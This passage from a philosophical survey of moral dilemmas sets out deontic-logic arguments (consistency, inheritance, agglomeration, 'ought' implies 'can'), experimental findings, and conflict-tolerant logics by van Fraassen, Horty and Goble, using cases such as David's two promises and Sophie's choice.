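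Counting impossible options as alternatives also covers ties, which the methods based on incomparability miss, and it partly answers Dreier. Each of David's calls is wrong because it is worse than another option, not because a comparison is missing. But that other option is not available to him, so anyone who thinks that "ought" implies "can" will deny that it is relevant to what he ought to do.

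Even someone who rejects that principle has to say which impossible acts count. One might include only combinations of acts that the person could do separately. David can call either his wife or his friend, and Sophie can save either child, so their cases would still be dilemmas. Curing every disease by snapping one's fingers would not count, because it is not such a combination.

But this restriction gives the wrong result for the accident on the way to lunch. You can stay with the victim or keep your lunch date, but you can't do both. Since doing both would be better than staying and breaking your promise, staying would be wrong. Yet staying is the standard example of a right act that overrides a lesser duty. To exclude the case, a theorist could count an impossible combination only when neither of the duties in it overrides the other. This doesn't answer Brink's reply that David need keep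 only one of two equally strong promises. Including the double call among David's options assumes that this reply is mistaken, so it cannot show that both of his calls are wrong.

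## The arguments from the logic of "ought"

Anyone who refuses to count David's impossible double call among his options relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Opponents of dilemmas have used this principle, along with a few others about obligation, to argue that dilemmas are impossible. Each argument derives a contradiction from a supposed dilemma and two principles that seem plausible, so a believer in dilemmas has to reject one of the principles.

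### Two derivations

Let A be David's calling his wife at five and B his calling his friend at five. If he is in a dilemma of the usual sort, O(A) and O(B) are both true, and he cannot do both A and B.

So far there is no contradiction. Even O(A) and O(not-A) do not formally contradict each other, because the denial of "David ought to call his wife" is "it is not the case that David ought to call her", which is weaker than "David ought not to call her". W. D. Ross seems to have missed this when he called "I ought to keep the promise" and "I ought to break it" inconsistent. Sayre-McCord compares such pairs with "it is possible for me to leave the room" and "it is possible for me not to leave the room", which are usually both true. "Ought" may behave differently from "possible", but showing this requires a further principle.

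The first argument uses deontic consistency, the principle that the same action cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. It also uses the principle that if one action is obligatory, and doing it necessarily involves doing another, then the second is obligatory too. This second principle can be called *inheritance*.

1. David ought to call his wife: O(A).
2. David ought to call his friend: O(B).
3. He cannot do both, so necessarily, if he calls his friend, he does not call his wife.
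4. By inheritance, lines 2 and 3 imply that he ought not to call his wife: O(not-A).
5. By consistency, line 1 implies that it is not the case that he ought not to call his wife: not O(not-A).

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

The second argument starts from the same dilemma but combines "ought" implies "can" with agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both.

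1. David ought to call his wife, and he ought to call his friend: O(A) and O(B).
2. By agglomeration, he ought to call both: O(A and B).
3. Since "ought" implies "can", he ought to call both only if he can call both.
4. He cannot call both, so it is not the case that he ought to: not O(A and B).

Here lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The two arguments have no principle in common, so anyone who believes that dilemmas exist has to give up at least one principle from each.

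Most of the debate has concerned the second argument, perhaps because Williams's *Ethical Consistency* was so influential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, because the first argument's principles have a better claim to be true by virtue of what "ought" means. Brink, too, derived further paradoxes from dilemmas, and he thought these paradoxes had "more secure deontic foundations" than the familiar one.

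### Obligatory, therefore permissible

Deontic consistency follows from two simpler principles:

1. What is obligatory is permissible: if O(A), then P(A).
2. If an act is permissible, there is no obligation to refrain from it: if P(A), then not O(not-A).

If David ought to call his wife, then he may call her, and if he may call her, he is under no obligation not to. These two principles together entail consistency, so anyone who rejects consistency must reject at least one of them. The second is half of duality. The derivation does not use the other half, that an act is permissible whenever there is no obligation to refrain from it. Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought a deontic logic without consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

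According to Sayre-McCord, defenders of dilemmas usually reject the first of the two principles. On their view, permission is relative to a set of considerations. From the point of view of David's promise to his wife, calling her is both required and permissible, but from the point of view of his promise to his friend, it is neither. Obligation and permission are still linked, but only within each point of view.

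This would be uncontroversial as an account of prima facie obligations. But the dispute is about obligations that remain once David has weighed everything, and it is unclear why permission should still be relative to one promise then. Someone who believes in dilemmas could answer that weighing sometimes ends in two separate verdicts and no combined one. That may be coherent, but it gives up much of what people ordinarily mean by "all things considered".

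According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Holbo (2002) suggested a more complicated answer, that the principles hold only in ideal worlds. In the actual world they are useful rules of thumb, because they prompt people in a conflict to look for a permissible option, though there may be none. This would explain why the principles seem so obvious. But people need to know what follows from their obligations mainly when things have gone wrong, and under Holbo's proposal the principles don't hold in those circumstances.

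### What a duty brings with it

People rely on inheritance whenever they reason from an end to the means. If David ought to call his wife at five and can't do so without charging his phone, he ought to charge it. McConnell points out that Lemmon and van Fraassen accepted the principle even though they believed in dilemmas. Others who believe in dilemmas reject it to escape the first argument. Unlike most of the principles, it also faces objections unrelated to dilemmas.

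The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontic logic collects several of these objections. One comes from Alf Ross (a different philosopher from W. D. Ross), who in 1941 gave the example of someone who ought to mail a letter. Mailing it necessarily involves mailing it or burning it, so by inheritance the person ought to mail it or burn it, a duty that it seems they could fulfil by burning it. In Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Helping a robbed man involves his having been robbed, so it seems to follow that Smith ought to have been robbed. In Forrester's example of 1984, John Doe is going to kill his mother, and if he is going to kill her, he ought to kill her gently. So he ought to kill her gently, and since killing gently is killing, he ought to kill her.

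None of these is decisive. The robbery is over and was never under Jones's control, so a version of inheritance limited to what the person can still do or avoid would exclude it. The conclusion about the letter may be true but misleading, because a speaker who knows that the letter ought to be posted would normally say so. In the case of the gentle murderer, one can deny that "if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently" and "he kills her" together imply that he ought to kill her gently.

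The word "necessarily" is another weak point in the first argument. In standard deontic logic, inheritance covers only what follows logically from an act. David's inability to make two telephone calls at once is physical, not logical, so the argument needs a stronger principle, on which obligation extends to whatever an obligatory act physically involves, including side effects. On this principle, if David ought to call his friend and the call is bound to wake the friend's baby, he ought to wake the baby. A believer in dilemmas could accept inheritance for means and reject it for side effects. David does not call his friend *by* failing to call his wife, so his duty to call his friend would not imply a duty not to call his wife. This reply is less plausible for Sophie, who can save one child only by giving up the other.

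Rejecting inheritance does not save every dilemma. Lemmon described someone who has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. Likewise, if David had promised his wife a call at five and promised his friend not to call her then, O(A) and O(not-A) would both be true without any appeal to inheritance. To count this as a dilemma, a believer in dilemmas has to reject deontic consistency. Such a conflict is also hard to redescribe as one between two different positive acts, as Williams did with Agamemnon's, because David promised his friend an omission.

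### Agglomeration

McConnell gives two reasons for accepting agglomeration. It is intuitively plausible, since someone who ought to buy bread and ought to post a letter surely ought to do both. It also fits a close analogy between obligation and necessity, and between permission and possibility. If it is necessary that A and necessary that B, it is necessary that both A and B. Possibility does not combine this way, and neither does permission. You may be permitted to give your only spare ticket to Ann and permitted to give it to Ben, but you can't give it to both.

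The analogy with necessity breaks down, though, over whether obligations can conflict. Whatever is necessary in the ordinary sense is true, so two necessary things can never exclude each other. But people often fail to do what they ought to do, so there is no similar guarantee that their obligations are compatible. The analogy shows that agglomeration is a natural principle for a logician to adopt, but not that David's two promises must combine into a duty to keep both.

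Williams, and later van Fraassen, rejected agglomeration. Williams pointed out that other evaluations don't combine. It may be sensible to do one thing and sensible to do another, but foolish to do both, as with two medicines that are safe only separately. Opponents can reply that "sensible" here means much the same as "permissible", which everybody agrees does not combine. They can add that "ought" seems to combine, since a patient whose doctor says that he ought to take the first medicine and that he ought to take the second will take both.

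David's promises give a better reason to doubt agglomeration. Each promise gives him a duty he can perform, owed to someone who is waiting for his call. Agglomeration adds a third duty, to make both calls, which he cannot perform and never promised to anyone. Deontic logicians distinguish the claim that no single impossible thing is obligatory from the claim that no two obligations conflict. Agglomeration removes this distinction because it turns every pair of conflicting duties into one impossible duty. Without agglomeration, a believer in dilemmas can hold that morality sometimes makes incompatible demands but never a single demand that nobody could meet. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, most believers reject agglomeration because they are reluctant to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can".

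They still have to explain why the inference about the bread and the letter is good. The obvious suggestion is that duties combine only when a person can fulfil them together, though building a logic on that takes some work.

Conflicts between two people suggest why agglomeration is appealing. In an example of McConnell's, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll for her birthday, and the only shop in town has one left. Each of them ought to buy it, and each can, but they can't both buy it. No contradiction follows, because agglomeration combines only the duties of one person. McConnell explains that nobody can choose the compound act of Sally's buying the doll and Frank's buying it. A single person, by contrast, has to settle on one course of action, and it is natural to expect it to include all of that person's duties. Believers in dilemmas and their opponents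 disagree about whether morality has to meet that expectation.

### "Ought" implies "can"

Yishai Cohen's version of the principle is that, necessarily, if a person ought to do something at a certain time, then at that time she can do it. "Can" covers opportunity as well as ability, and "ought" refers to obligation that is all-things-considered and, in Cohen's term, objective. A person may have good reason to believe that she can do something when she can't, and she may then have a subjective obligation that she is unable to fulfil.

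The usual argument for the principle that "ought" implies "can" is that moral judgments are meant to guide action, and nobody can act on an instruction to do the impossible. The principle also limits how much morality can demand. If people are incapable of giving away most of what they own, for example, the principle implies that they have no duty to do so.

Some logical systems include the principle as a theorem, but this is weak support for it. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently proposed that an act is obligatory when it is necessary for meeting all moral demands. They added the axiom that it is possible to meet all the demands. It follows that every obligatory act is possible, since it is part of something possible. But a believer in dilemmas will reject the axiom, because David's problem is that he cannot meet all the demands on him.

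Lemmon and Roger Trigg (1971) took dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought" implies "can". On their view, David ought to make both calls although he can't. This cannot persuade an opponent who denies that there are any dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that each side needs independent reasons, or the result is a standoff. It says that Sinnott-Armstrong has made the greatest effort to supply them among those who believe in dilemmas.

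One independent reason to doubt that "ought" implies "can" concerns people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Suppose you have promised to repay a loan this evening and you gamble the money away at lunch. If inability cancelled the obligation, you could escape it by gambling. Defenders of the principle answer that you had an obligation at lunch not to gamble the money, and you violated it then. By evening, they say, you owe an apology and a new plan for repayment, and it adds nothing to insist that you still ought to hand over money you don't have. A second reason is that "I couldn't" seems to excuse the failure to fulfil an obligation, and if there had been no obligation, there would be nothing to excuse. Defenders can reply that "I couldn't" may be a way of denying that one had the obligation.

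Both reasons concern a single act that the person can't perform. David can make either call, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" is consistent with each duty taken separately. It rules out only the combined duty to make both calls, which he has only if agglomeration is true. One could therefore think that the gambler still ought to pay and also agree with Williams about David.

Opponents of dilemmas can also defend "ought" implies "can" as a moral principle rather than as part of the meaning of "ought". The second argument would then show only that dilemmas conflict with a plausible moral claim, not that the idea of a dilemma is incoherent.

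### Experiments on "ought" and "can"

If the principle is part of what "ought" means, ordinary speakers should be unwilling to say that people ought to do what they can't. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight experiments. Participants read about someone unable to do something that morality would normally require, then chose from fixed answers about that person's obligations and abilities. Across the experiments, Buckwalter and Turri varied the kind, duration and extent of the inability, the moral vocabulary and the seriousness of the consequences. They found that participants repeatedly attributed obligations to people they also judged unable to fulfil them. Judgments of blame did depend on ability, and Buckwalter and Turri suggested that common-sense morality accepts "blame implies can" instead.

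In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments. In the first, most participants judged that a man ought to keep a promise he could not keep, but only when the inability was his own fault. In the second, these judgments were associated with judgments of blame but not of ability. The third compared moral with non-moral uses of "ought". According to Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), the effect appeared only when the person had a moral obligation and was to blame for being unable to fulfil it. They took this to show that participants understood the words and were not just giving the same answer in every case.

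Henne and colleagues regard the two sets of results as consistent, and both count against the principle as an account of ordinary usage. But fault was decisive for Chituc and colleagues' participants, whereas Buckwalter and Turri found that people attributed obligations to agents who couldn't fulfil them across many kinds of inability.

Turri later proposed, in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, that "ought" implies "can" in one of its uses but not in another. People use "ought" to describe responsibilities, which can exceed a person's abilities. They also use it to encourage, and it is not worth encouraging anybody to do the impossible. Two further experiments supported this theory, and a third examined how context affects which use people have in mind. If Turri is right, whether people accept that "ought" implies "can" depends on what they are using "ought" to do.

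These findings matter most to philosophers who call the principle a conceptual truth and rely on ordinary usage to support it, and much less to those who defend it as a moral principle, since most people could be wrong about morality. It is also unclear which obligation the participants had in mind. Someone who thinks that the promise still has some moral weight, or that the man ought to have kept himself free, may choose "he ought to keep it" from a short list of answers without believing that he has an all-things-considered obligation at that point.

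The experiments also concern a person who cannot do one particular thing, so testing the second argument would require asking whether David ought to make *both* calls. If fault affects the answers as Chituc and colleagues found, people might say that David, who carelessly made the second promise, ought to make both calls, but deny that Sophie ought to save both children. That result would be unwelcome for Lemmon and Trigg's approach, because Sophie's case is the one that believers in dilemmas most want to keep.

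### Marcus on consistent rules

Marcus tried to answer the charge of inconsistency more directly. She modelled her test for the consistency of rules on the logicians' test for sentences. Sentences are consistent if all of them are true in some possible situation, and rules are consistent if people in some possible world could always obey all of them. The rule of Vallentyne's club passes this test.

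McConnell accepts the definition but thinks it does not help a person facing a conflict. His example is a criminal defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. The two rules are consistent by Marcus's definition because there is a possible world in which clients never lie under oath. A lawyer whose client has just lied under oath learns nothing from this about what to do. McConnell suspects that Kant, Mill and Ross were worried about this lack of guidance and mistook it for inconsistency.

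Marcus's definition does not answer the two derivations either. It applies to rules, whereas the derivations concern what the rules imply about a particular situation. "Keep your promises" is a consistent rule, but if it implies that David ought to make each call, adding the other principles still produces the contradictions. Marcus does show that a conflict does not imply that the rules are inconsistent.

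She also concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions to minimize such conflicts. A legal profession could decide in advance which of the lawyer's duties takes priority, and David could keep a diary. This guidance is useful, but it doesn't help someone already in a dilemma.

### Which type of dilemma the arguments reach

Both derivations begin with two obligations, but a prohibition dilemma contains only prohibitions. In David's case, it is wrong to call his wife, wrong to call his friend and wrong to call neither. To apply either argument, an opponent must first infer that if an act is wrong, one ought to omit it. The derivation of deontic consistency did not need this half of duality.

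If the inference is sound, David ought not to call his wife, ought not to call his friend, and ought not to call neither. He can fulfil any two of these duties, but not all three. Calling neither fulfils the first two, calling his friend fulfils the first and third, and calling his wife fulfils the second and third. To derive a contradiction, an opponent has to use agglomeration to combine the first two into a duty to call neither, which conflicts with the third.

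Someone who rejects agglomeration can keep duality and all the other principles and still hold that each of David's three options is wrong. Given duality, the two types of dilemma coincide only on the assumption that omitting an act is permissible if and only if some way of omitting it is permissible, and part of that assumption is equivalent to agglomeration. This position requires at least three options. If a person can only go or stay, and both are wrong, then he ought to stay and ought to go, so his obligations conflict directly.

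For those who keep agglomeration, everything depends on whether obligation is weak or strong. Take again the set G of a person's permissible options, and leave error theory aside, so that "wrong" means the same as "not permissible". Some acts, such as not calling his wife, are open to David in more than one way, so the definitions need a slight extension:

- An act is permissible when at least one option in G is a way of doing it.
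- An act is weakly obligatory when no option in G is a way of failing to do it.
- An act is strongly obligatory when it is weakly obligatory and G is not empty.

If G contains at least one option, all six principles hold in both senses. The table shows which of them still hold in every situation if G may be empty, as it is in a prohibition dilemma.

| Principle | Weak obligation | Strong obligation |
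|---|---|---|
| Deontic consistency: if O(A), then not O(not-A) | Fails | Holds |
| What is obligatory is permissible: if O(A), then P(A) | Fails | Holds |
| Inheritance: if A necessarily involves B and O(A), then O(B) | Holds | Holds |
| Agglomeration: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B) | Holds | Holds |
| "Ought" implies "can": if O(A), then A is possible | Fails | Holds |
| Duality: P(A) if and only if not O(not-A) | Holds | Fails |

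When G is empty, every act is weakly obligatory, even the impossible act of making both calls. Agglomeration then holds and "ought" implies "can" fails, which seems to favour Lemmon and Trigg over Williams. The result reverses if we stipulate that only possible acts can be weakly obligatory. Each call is still weakly obligatory but the pair is not, so "ought" implies "can" holds and agglomeration fails. For weak obligation, the dispute may therefore be little more than a choice about whether to call acts that nobody can perform "obligatory".

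In the strong sense, nothing is obligatory when G is empty. Each of the first five principles applies only if something is obligatory, so an empty G cannot be a counterexample to any of them. But the half of duality that Vallentyne gives up does fail, because David has no strong obligation to refrain from calling his wife, yet he is not permitted to call her.

A person who believes in prohibition dilemmas can therefore accept every principle used in the two derivations, provided that "ought" expresses strong obligation. But the usual description of a dilemma is then false. If all David's options are wrong, it is neither true that he ought to call his wife nor true that he ought to call his friend. The believer therefore can't say that calling his friend is wrong because he has a strong obligation to call his wife, and has to say instead that it is wrong because breaking promises is prohibited.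 The rule of Vallentyne's club is easy to treat as a prohibition, but the case of Sartre's student is harder, because he seems to have two duties and would have to think of them as a ban on abandoning his mother and a ban on abandoning the fight.

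## Logics that allow obligations to conflict

Some believers in dilemmas want to say that David ought to make each call, not merely that all his options are prohibited. They need a logic in which obligations can conflict. The obvious way to get one is to delete deontic consistency from the standard system. A dilemma is then no longer a contradiction, but the resulting logic has a consequence that is arguably worse.

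### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, adds three principles about obligation to ordinary logic:

1. Every truth of logic is obligatory. (Logicians include this mostly for technical convenience.)
2. If "if A, then B" is obligatory and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
3. Deontic consistency: if O(A), then not O(not-A).

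The first two principles entail inheritance even without the third. If A logically entails B, then "if A, then B" is a truth of logic and therefore obligatory, so by the second principle anyone who ought to do A ought to do B. Agglomeration follows similarly from the logical truth "if A, then if B, then both A and B".

In one version of David's case, he has promised his wife that he will call her at five and promised his friend that he won't. Let A be his calling her and B be his setting fire to the post office.

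1. He ought to call her and ought not to call her: O(A) and O(not-A).
2. By agglomeration, he ought to do both: O(A and not-A).
3. In ordinary logic a contradiction entails every statement, so "A and not-A" entails B.
4. By inheritance, he ought to set fire to the post office: O(B).

Since B can be anything, everything is obligatory, including leaving the post office alone. Deontic logicians call this *deontic explosion*. Lemmon's 1962 proposal, which gave up "ought" implies "can" but kept agglomeration and inheritance, leads to it.

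This is the right result for weak obligation, since every act is weakly obligatory when no option is permissible. But people who say that David ought to keep his promises don't mean "ought" in a sense that implies he also ought to commit arson. If ordinary duties can conflict, their logic has to differ from the logic of weak obligation.

### Obligations from separate imperatives

*The Logic of Conditional Obligation* (van Fraassen 1972) based obligation on the values of possible outcomes. On this account, a person ought to do A if some outcome in which he does A has a higher value than any outcome in which he doesn't. Obligations therefore can't conflict. If David's two calls are equally good and better than silence, he ought to make one or the other, but he has no obligation to make either one in particular.

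A year later, in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973), van Fraassen argued against the view that what people ought to do is exactly what is better on the whole by some scale of values. He supposed instead that obligations come from imperatives, such as commands or the demands of conscience, and that several can be in force at once.

On the simplest account of this kind, a person ought to do something if it is necessary for obeying at least one imperative that he can obey. Sartre's student is under two imperatives, to join the fight and to look after his mother. He ought to go to England because of the first and stay because of the second. No single imperative requires him to do both, so agglomeration fails and the conflict does not imply that he ought to do everything.

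This account is too weak, as an example of John Horty's shows. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and his religion or conscience forbids him to fight:

1. Smith ought to fight or perform alternative service.
2. Smith ought not to fight.
3. So Smith ought to perform alternative service.

The conclusion seems to follow, but only from the two imperatives together. Smith could obey the first by fighting and the second by staying in bed, so neither alone makes service necessary. A logic without any agglomeration cannot combine them, so it cannot derive the conclusion.

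One could object that the conclusion is unnecessary, since Smith will perform the service anyway if he does what the two premises require. Horty answers that other duties may depend on the conclusion. For example, it might be that if Smith ought to perform alternative service, he also ought to enrol in a training programme. We would then need the conclusion to infer that he ought to enrol.

The example also counts against trying to make conflicts harmless by simply distinguishing "legally ought" from "ought according to conscience". Neither the law nor Smith's conscience requires him to perform alternative service in particular. The conclusion that he ought to perform it therefore needs an "ought" that covers both sources, and conflicts can arise again for that "ought".

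Van Fraassen credited this difficulty to Robert Stalnaker and gave a second account that avoids it. Each possible course of action has a *score*, the set of imperatives that the person obeys by taking it. A person ought to do A if there is a course including A whose score is not contained in the score of any course without A. In other words, there is some set of imperatives that can all be obeyed only if the person does A.

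| Smith's course | Imperatives obeyed |
|---|---|
| Serves without fighting | "Fight or serve" and "don't fight" |
| Fights without serving | "Fight or serve" |
| Does neither | "Don't fight" |

Smith can obey both imperatives only by serving, so he ought to serve. The student can obey one imperative by going to England or the other by staying, but he cannot obey both. Neither score contains the other, so he ought to go and he also ought to stay. He has no obligation to burn down the post office, because he could get any possible score without burning it.

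### Horty's default rules

Horty reconstructed this semantics with *default rules*, which computer scientists use to model reasoning from generalisations that have exceptions. A default rule lets one draw a conclusion unless something conflicts with it. In the stock example, Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. The two rules support contradictory conclusions about Nixon, so there are two *extensions*, or sets of conclusions that one could reach by applying as many of the rules as possible without contradiction.

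When each imperative becomes a default rule, an extension describes what someone does if they obey as many of the imperatives as can be obeyed together. Smith's rules are compatible, so they give one extension, in which he performs alternative service. The student's rules give two extensions, one in which he goes to England and one in which he stays with his mother.

Horty then distinguishes two ways of deriving obligations from the extensions. On the *conflict account*, which agrees with van Fraassen's second account, a person ought to do whatever belongs to at least one extension. On the *disjunctive account*, a person ought to do only what belongs to every extension.

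| Claim about the student | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| He ought to go to England | True | False |
| He ought to stay with his mother | True | False |
| He ought to do both | False | False |
| He ought to do one or the other | True | True |
| He ought to burn down the post office | False | False |

The accounts disagree only when there is more than one extension. Both imply that Smith ought to perform alternative service. They also agree about the accident on the way to lunch if the rule about helping takes priority over the rule about promises, because that priority removes the extension in which you keep the lunch date. So someone who adopts the conflict account doesn't have to treat every clash of duties as a dilemma.

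The conflict account also produces a notion of obligation that is neither weak nor strong in Vallentyne's sense. If we keep duality, an act is permissible only if there is no obligation to omit it. Going to England is then impermissible for the student because he ought to stay, staying is impermissible because he ought to go, and doing neither is impermissible because he ought to do one or the other. He is therefore in a prohibition dilemma. If the obligation were weak, doing neither would also be obligatory, but on this account it is not. His only obligations are the ones that someone describing his predicament would mention, along with what they entail.

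### Why a simple restriction fails

The semantics suggests an obvious axiom, that obligations combine whenever the person can fulfil them together, but Lou Goble shows why it fails in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues. Under this axiom, Smith's obligations would combine and the student's would not. The problem arises if we keep inheritance and suppose that the student ought to go to England and also ought not to.

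1. Since he ought to go, by inheritance he ought to go or burn down the post office.
2. Since he ought not to go, by inheritance he ought not to go, or else ought to burn it down: O(not-A or B).
3. He can fulfil both of these obligations, by burning it down, so the new axiom combines them.
4. Whether he goes or stays, he fulfils both only if he burns it down. So he ought to burn it down.

The axiom thus makes every *possible* act obligatory, which is again the logic of weak obligation, restricted to possible acts. The argument also shows that not every inference of Smith's form can be valid in a logic that keeps inheritance. The student ought to go or commit arson, and he ought not to go, but we don't want to conclude that he ought to commit arson.

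Van Fraassen's second account avoids the problem because it combines the original imperatives rather than the obligations that follow from them. Lines 1 and 2 come from imperatives that the student can't obey together, so the account never combines their consequences. The two-phase logic of van der Torre and Tan does something similar by letting one combine obligations and then derive their consequences, but not then combine those consequences.

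### Goble's systems

Goble sets three tests for a logic of conflicting obligations. The logic must allow obligations to conflict without inconsistency, must not make everything obligatory when they do, and must explain why inferences like Smith's seem valid. Later work has taken up these tests. For example, *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) develops a conflict-tolerant logic for RDF, a standard format for data on the web.

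One family of Goble's systems, called LUM, restricts inheritance instead of agglomeration. If A entails B, an obligation to do A implies an obligation to do B only when A is *unconflicted*, meaning that the person has no obligation not to do A. The student also has an obligation not to go to England, so his obligation to go no longer implies that he ought to go or commit arson. Smith's inference is still valid if we add the unstated premise that his duty not to fight is unconflicted. People seem to assume this when they read the example, since the law gives him an alternative to fighting.

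LUM loses other inferences, however. Suppose Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and also ought not to pay federal taxes but to volunteer to help the homeless. The conflict is about the taxes, so it seems that he still ought to register and still ought to volunteer. We can't derive both conclusions in LUM, because at least one of the two combined obligations is itself conflicted, and nothing follows by inheritance from a conflicted obligation. Goble concedes that the restriction seems ad hoc, with little to recommend it "except its success".

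A second system, *basic deontic logic* or BDL, allows agglomeration and every inference of Smith's form. It drops the rarely questioned principle that logically equivalent descriptions of an act are interchangeable after "ought". BDL allows only basic exchanges, such as replacing "A and B" with "B and A" or removing a double negation. The conclusion of an argument about what someone ought to do therefore can't mention anything, such as the post office, that the premises about his obligations didn't mention. BDL also blocks Alf Ross's inference from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post it or burn it.

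The table gives Goble's results for five systems.

| System | Does one conflict spread? | Smith's inference | Roberts's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logic without consistency | Yes, to everything | Kept | Kept |
| Inheritance without agglomeration | No | Lost | Kept |
| Inheritance with agglomeration of compatible obligations | Yes, to everything possible | Kept | Kept |
| LUM | No | Kept, with an added premise | Lost |
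| BDL | No | Kept | Kept |

BDL does best on these tests, but it had no semantics when Goble proposed it, meaning no account of what makes its statements about obligation true. Van Fraassen's approach explains where the student's obligations come from and why they don't spread, but it can't treat Smith's inference as valid by its form alone. That seems a minor drawback, since the same form of inference leads to bad conclusions in the student's case.

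### Changing the underlying logic

The explosion also depends on the principle that a contradiction entails everything. *Paraconsistent* logics reject this principle, so they can keep both agglomeration and inheritance without a conflict making everything obligatory. But they must also reject the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to B, since it would restore the principle. Smith's inference has the same pattern with "ought" added, so it is also invalid in these logics. Some defenders reply that the first premise means "it ought to be that if Smith does not fight, he serves", where "if" means more than "either he fights or he serves". The conclusion then follows from his duty not to fight. Others reply that people who draw the inference tacitly assume that no contradictions are involved.

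*Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) applies several of these logics to moral dilemmas and finds that whether a dilemma makes everything obligatory depends on how one defines prohibition. In the system C1D, "weak" dilemmas do not have this result. But everything does become obligatory if forbidding an act means requiring its omission in the full classical sense of "not", and the paper gives Sophie's case as an example. A logic that tolerates only weaker conflicts is of limited use to people who believe in dilemmas, because they care about Sophie's case more than any other.

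*Modal Extensions of CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics* (2026) follows Marcus in treating agglomeration as undesirable in a deontic logic. It also discusses CLuND, a paraconsistent system that can support a dialetheist view of morality, on which some contradictions are true. This is a much stronger claim than that dilemmas exist. Van Fraassen's student ought to go and ought not to go, but it is not both true and false that he ought to go.

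*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) continues the default-rule approach by developing formal rules of proof and applying them to conflicting requirements. For some of the hard cases, it adds special rules whose conclusions match people's intuitive verdicts. This is a reasonable way to represent those verdicts, but the match is then no evidence that they are correct.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) ask how an autonomous system should decide when norms conflict and its information may be wrong. In their framework, an agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight, judged either by its own beliefs or by the actual facts. If David's two promises had equal weight, either call would be a best choice, because it would break only one promise, while calling no one would break both. A believer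 in dilemmas can use this method to explain why David should call someone, and still hold that breaking the other promise is a wrong.

### What a consistent logic proves

Van Fraassen's semantics provides a model in which the student ought to go, ought not to go, and has no obligation to commit arson. This model proves that, given what "ought" means in that semantics, the two conflicting obligations are consistent and do not entail an obligation to commit arson. Opponents who think that conflicting obligations are unintelligible, or must make everything obligatory, therefore have to show that moral obligation can't work this way.

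The model does not show that anyone is in a dilemma, because it takes the imperatives as given. A logician can write down "join the fight" and "look after your mother" and work out what follows, but that can't establish that the student is morally required to do each, or that both requirements still hold once he has weighed them.

The model also doesn't show which kind of obligation it describes. Goble uses essentially the same definition for an "ought" that allows genuine conflicts and for prima facie obligations derived from more basic ones. Brink could therefore accept the conflict account as a description of the student's prima facie obligations, and use the disjunctive account for what the student ought to do all things considered. The disjunctive account is just as consistent as the conflict account, and it satisfies all the standard principles, including agglomeration, deontic consistency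 and "ought" implies "can".

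## Which moral rules would leave no permissible option

We can describe a prohibition dilemma in a consistent logic, but we need a moral theory to conclude that somebody is in one. Alasdair MacIntyre (1990) argued, against Williams and van Fraassen, that we cannot describe any facts about moral dilemmas without relying on a moral theory. If he is right, we have to ask what a theory must forbid to leave a person with no permissible option.

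A moral theory that only weighs reasons always leaves a permissible option. Alex Rajczi starts from such a theory in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* (2002). The theory requires the action with the strongest reasons behind it, and if two actions tie, it requires at most that the person do one or the other. Many people find this too simple because they also believe in absolute prohibitions, which forbid an action no matter what one could gain by it. If murder is absolutely prohibited, we can know it is wrong without comparing it with the alternatives, and nobody may commit one murder even to prevent several. If a theory includes prohibitions like this, it seems possible for all of a person's options to be prohibited.

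### Rules against doing things

The usual candidates for absolute prohibition are acts such as murder, torture and mutilation. All are things that people do, not things they allow to happen, and a person violates the prohibition only by acting freely. Rajczi argues that prohibitions of this kind cannot produce a dilemma:

1. A person who acts freely always has the option of doing nothing.
2. Doing nothing may allow something terrible to happen, but these prohibitions don't cover allowing.
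3. So doing nothing never violates them.
4. If some outside force or irresistible urge makes it impossible to do nothing, the person isn't acting freely and doesn't violate them either.

For example, nobody can be limited to killing one innocent person or killing another, because they can refrain from killing either.

Medieval writers used the same solution, according to Mann's review of M. V. Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*. In one case they discussed, a man is hiding a fugitive, and the fugitive's enemy asks where he is. The man would sin by betraying the fugitive, and in their view he would also sin by lying. The theologian Alexander of Hales thought that the man could say nothing, and that any resulting evil would be the enemy's doing. Isabella in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, whom McConnell discusses, could reason in the same way. Angelo, who governs the city,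 will spare her brother's life only if she sleeps with him. She believes that as a sister she must save her brother, and that as a nun she must not break her vow. If only the vow is absolute, she may refuse, and the execution is Angelo's act.

Sophie can refrain too. If her only absolute rule is never to hand over a child to be killed, her only permissible option is to refuse to choose, even though both children will then die. Anyone who finds that conclusion intolerable can drop the rule and weigh the deaths, or say that she is also forbidden to let her children die.

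| What the theory contains | Choosing one child | Refusing to choose |
|---|---|---|
| No absolute rules, only reasons to be weighed | Permissible | Wrong: two children die instead of one |
| An absolute rule against handing over a child to be killed | Wrong | Permissible |
| An absolute rule against allowing one's child to die when one could save that child | Wrong: she could have saved the other | Wrong: she could have saved either |

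The rule in the bottom row leaves Sophie no permissible option even without the rule against handing over a child.

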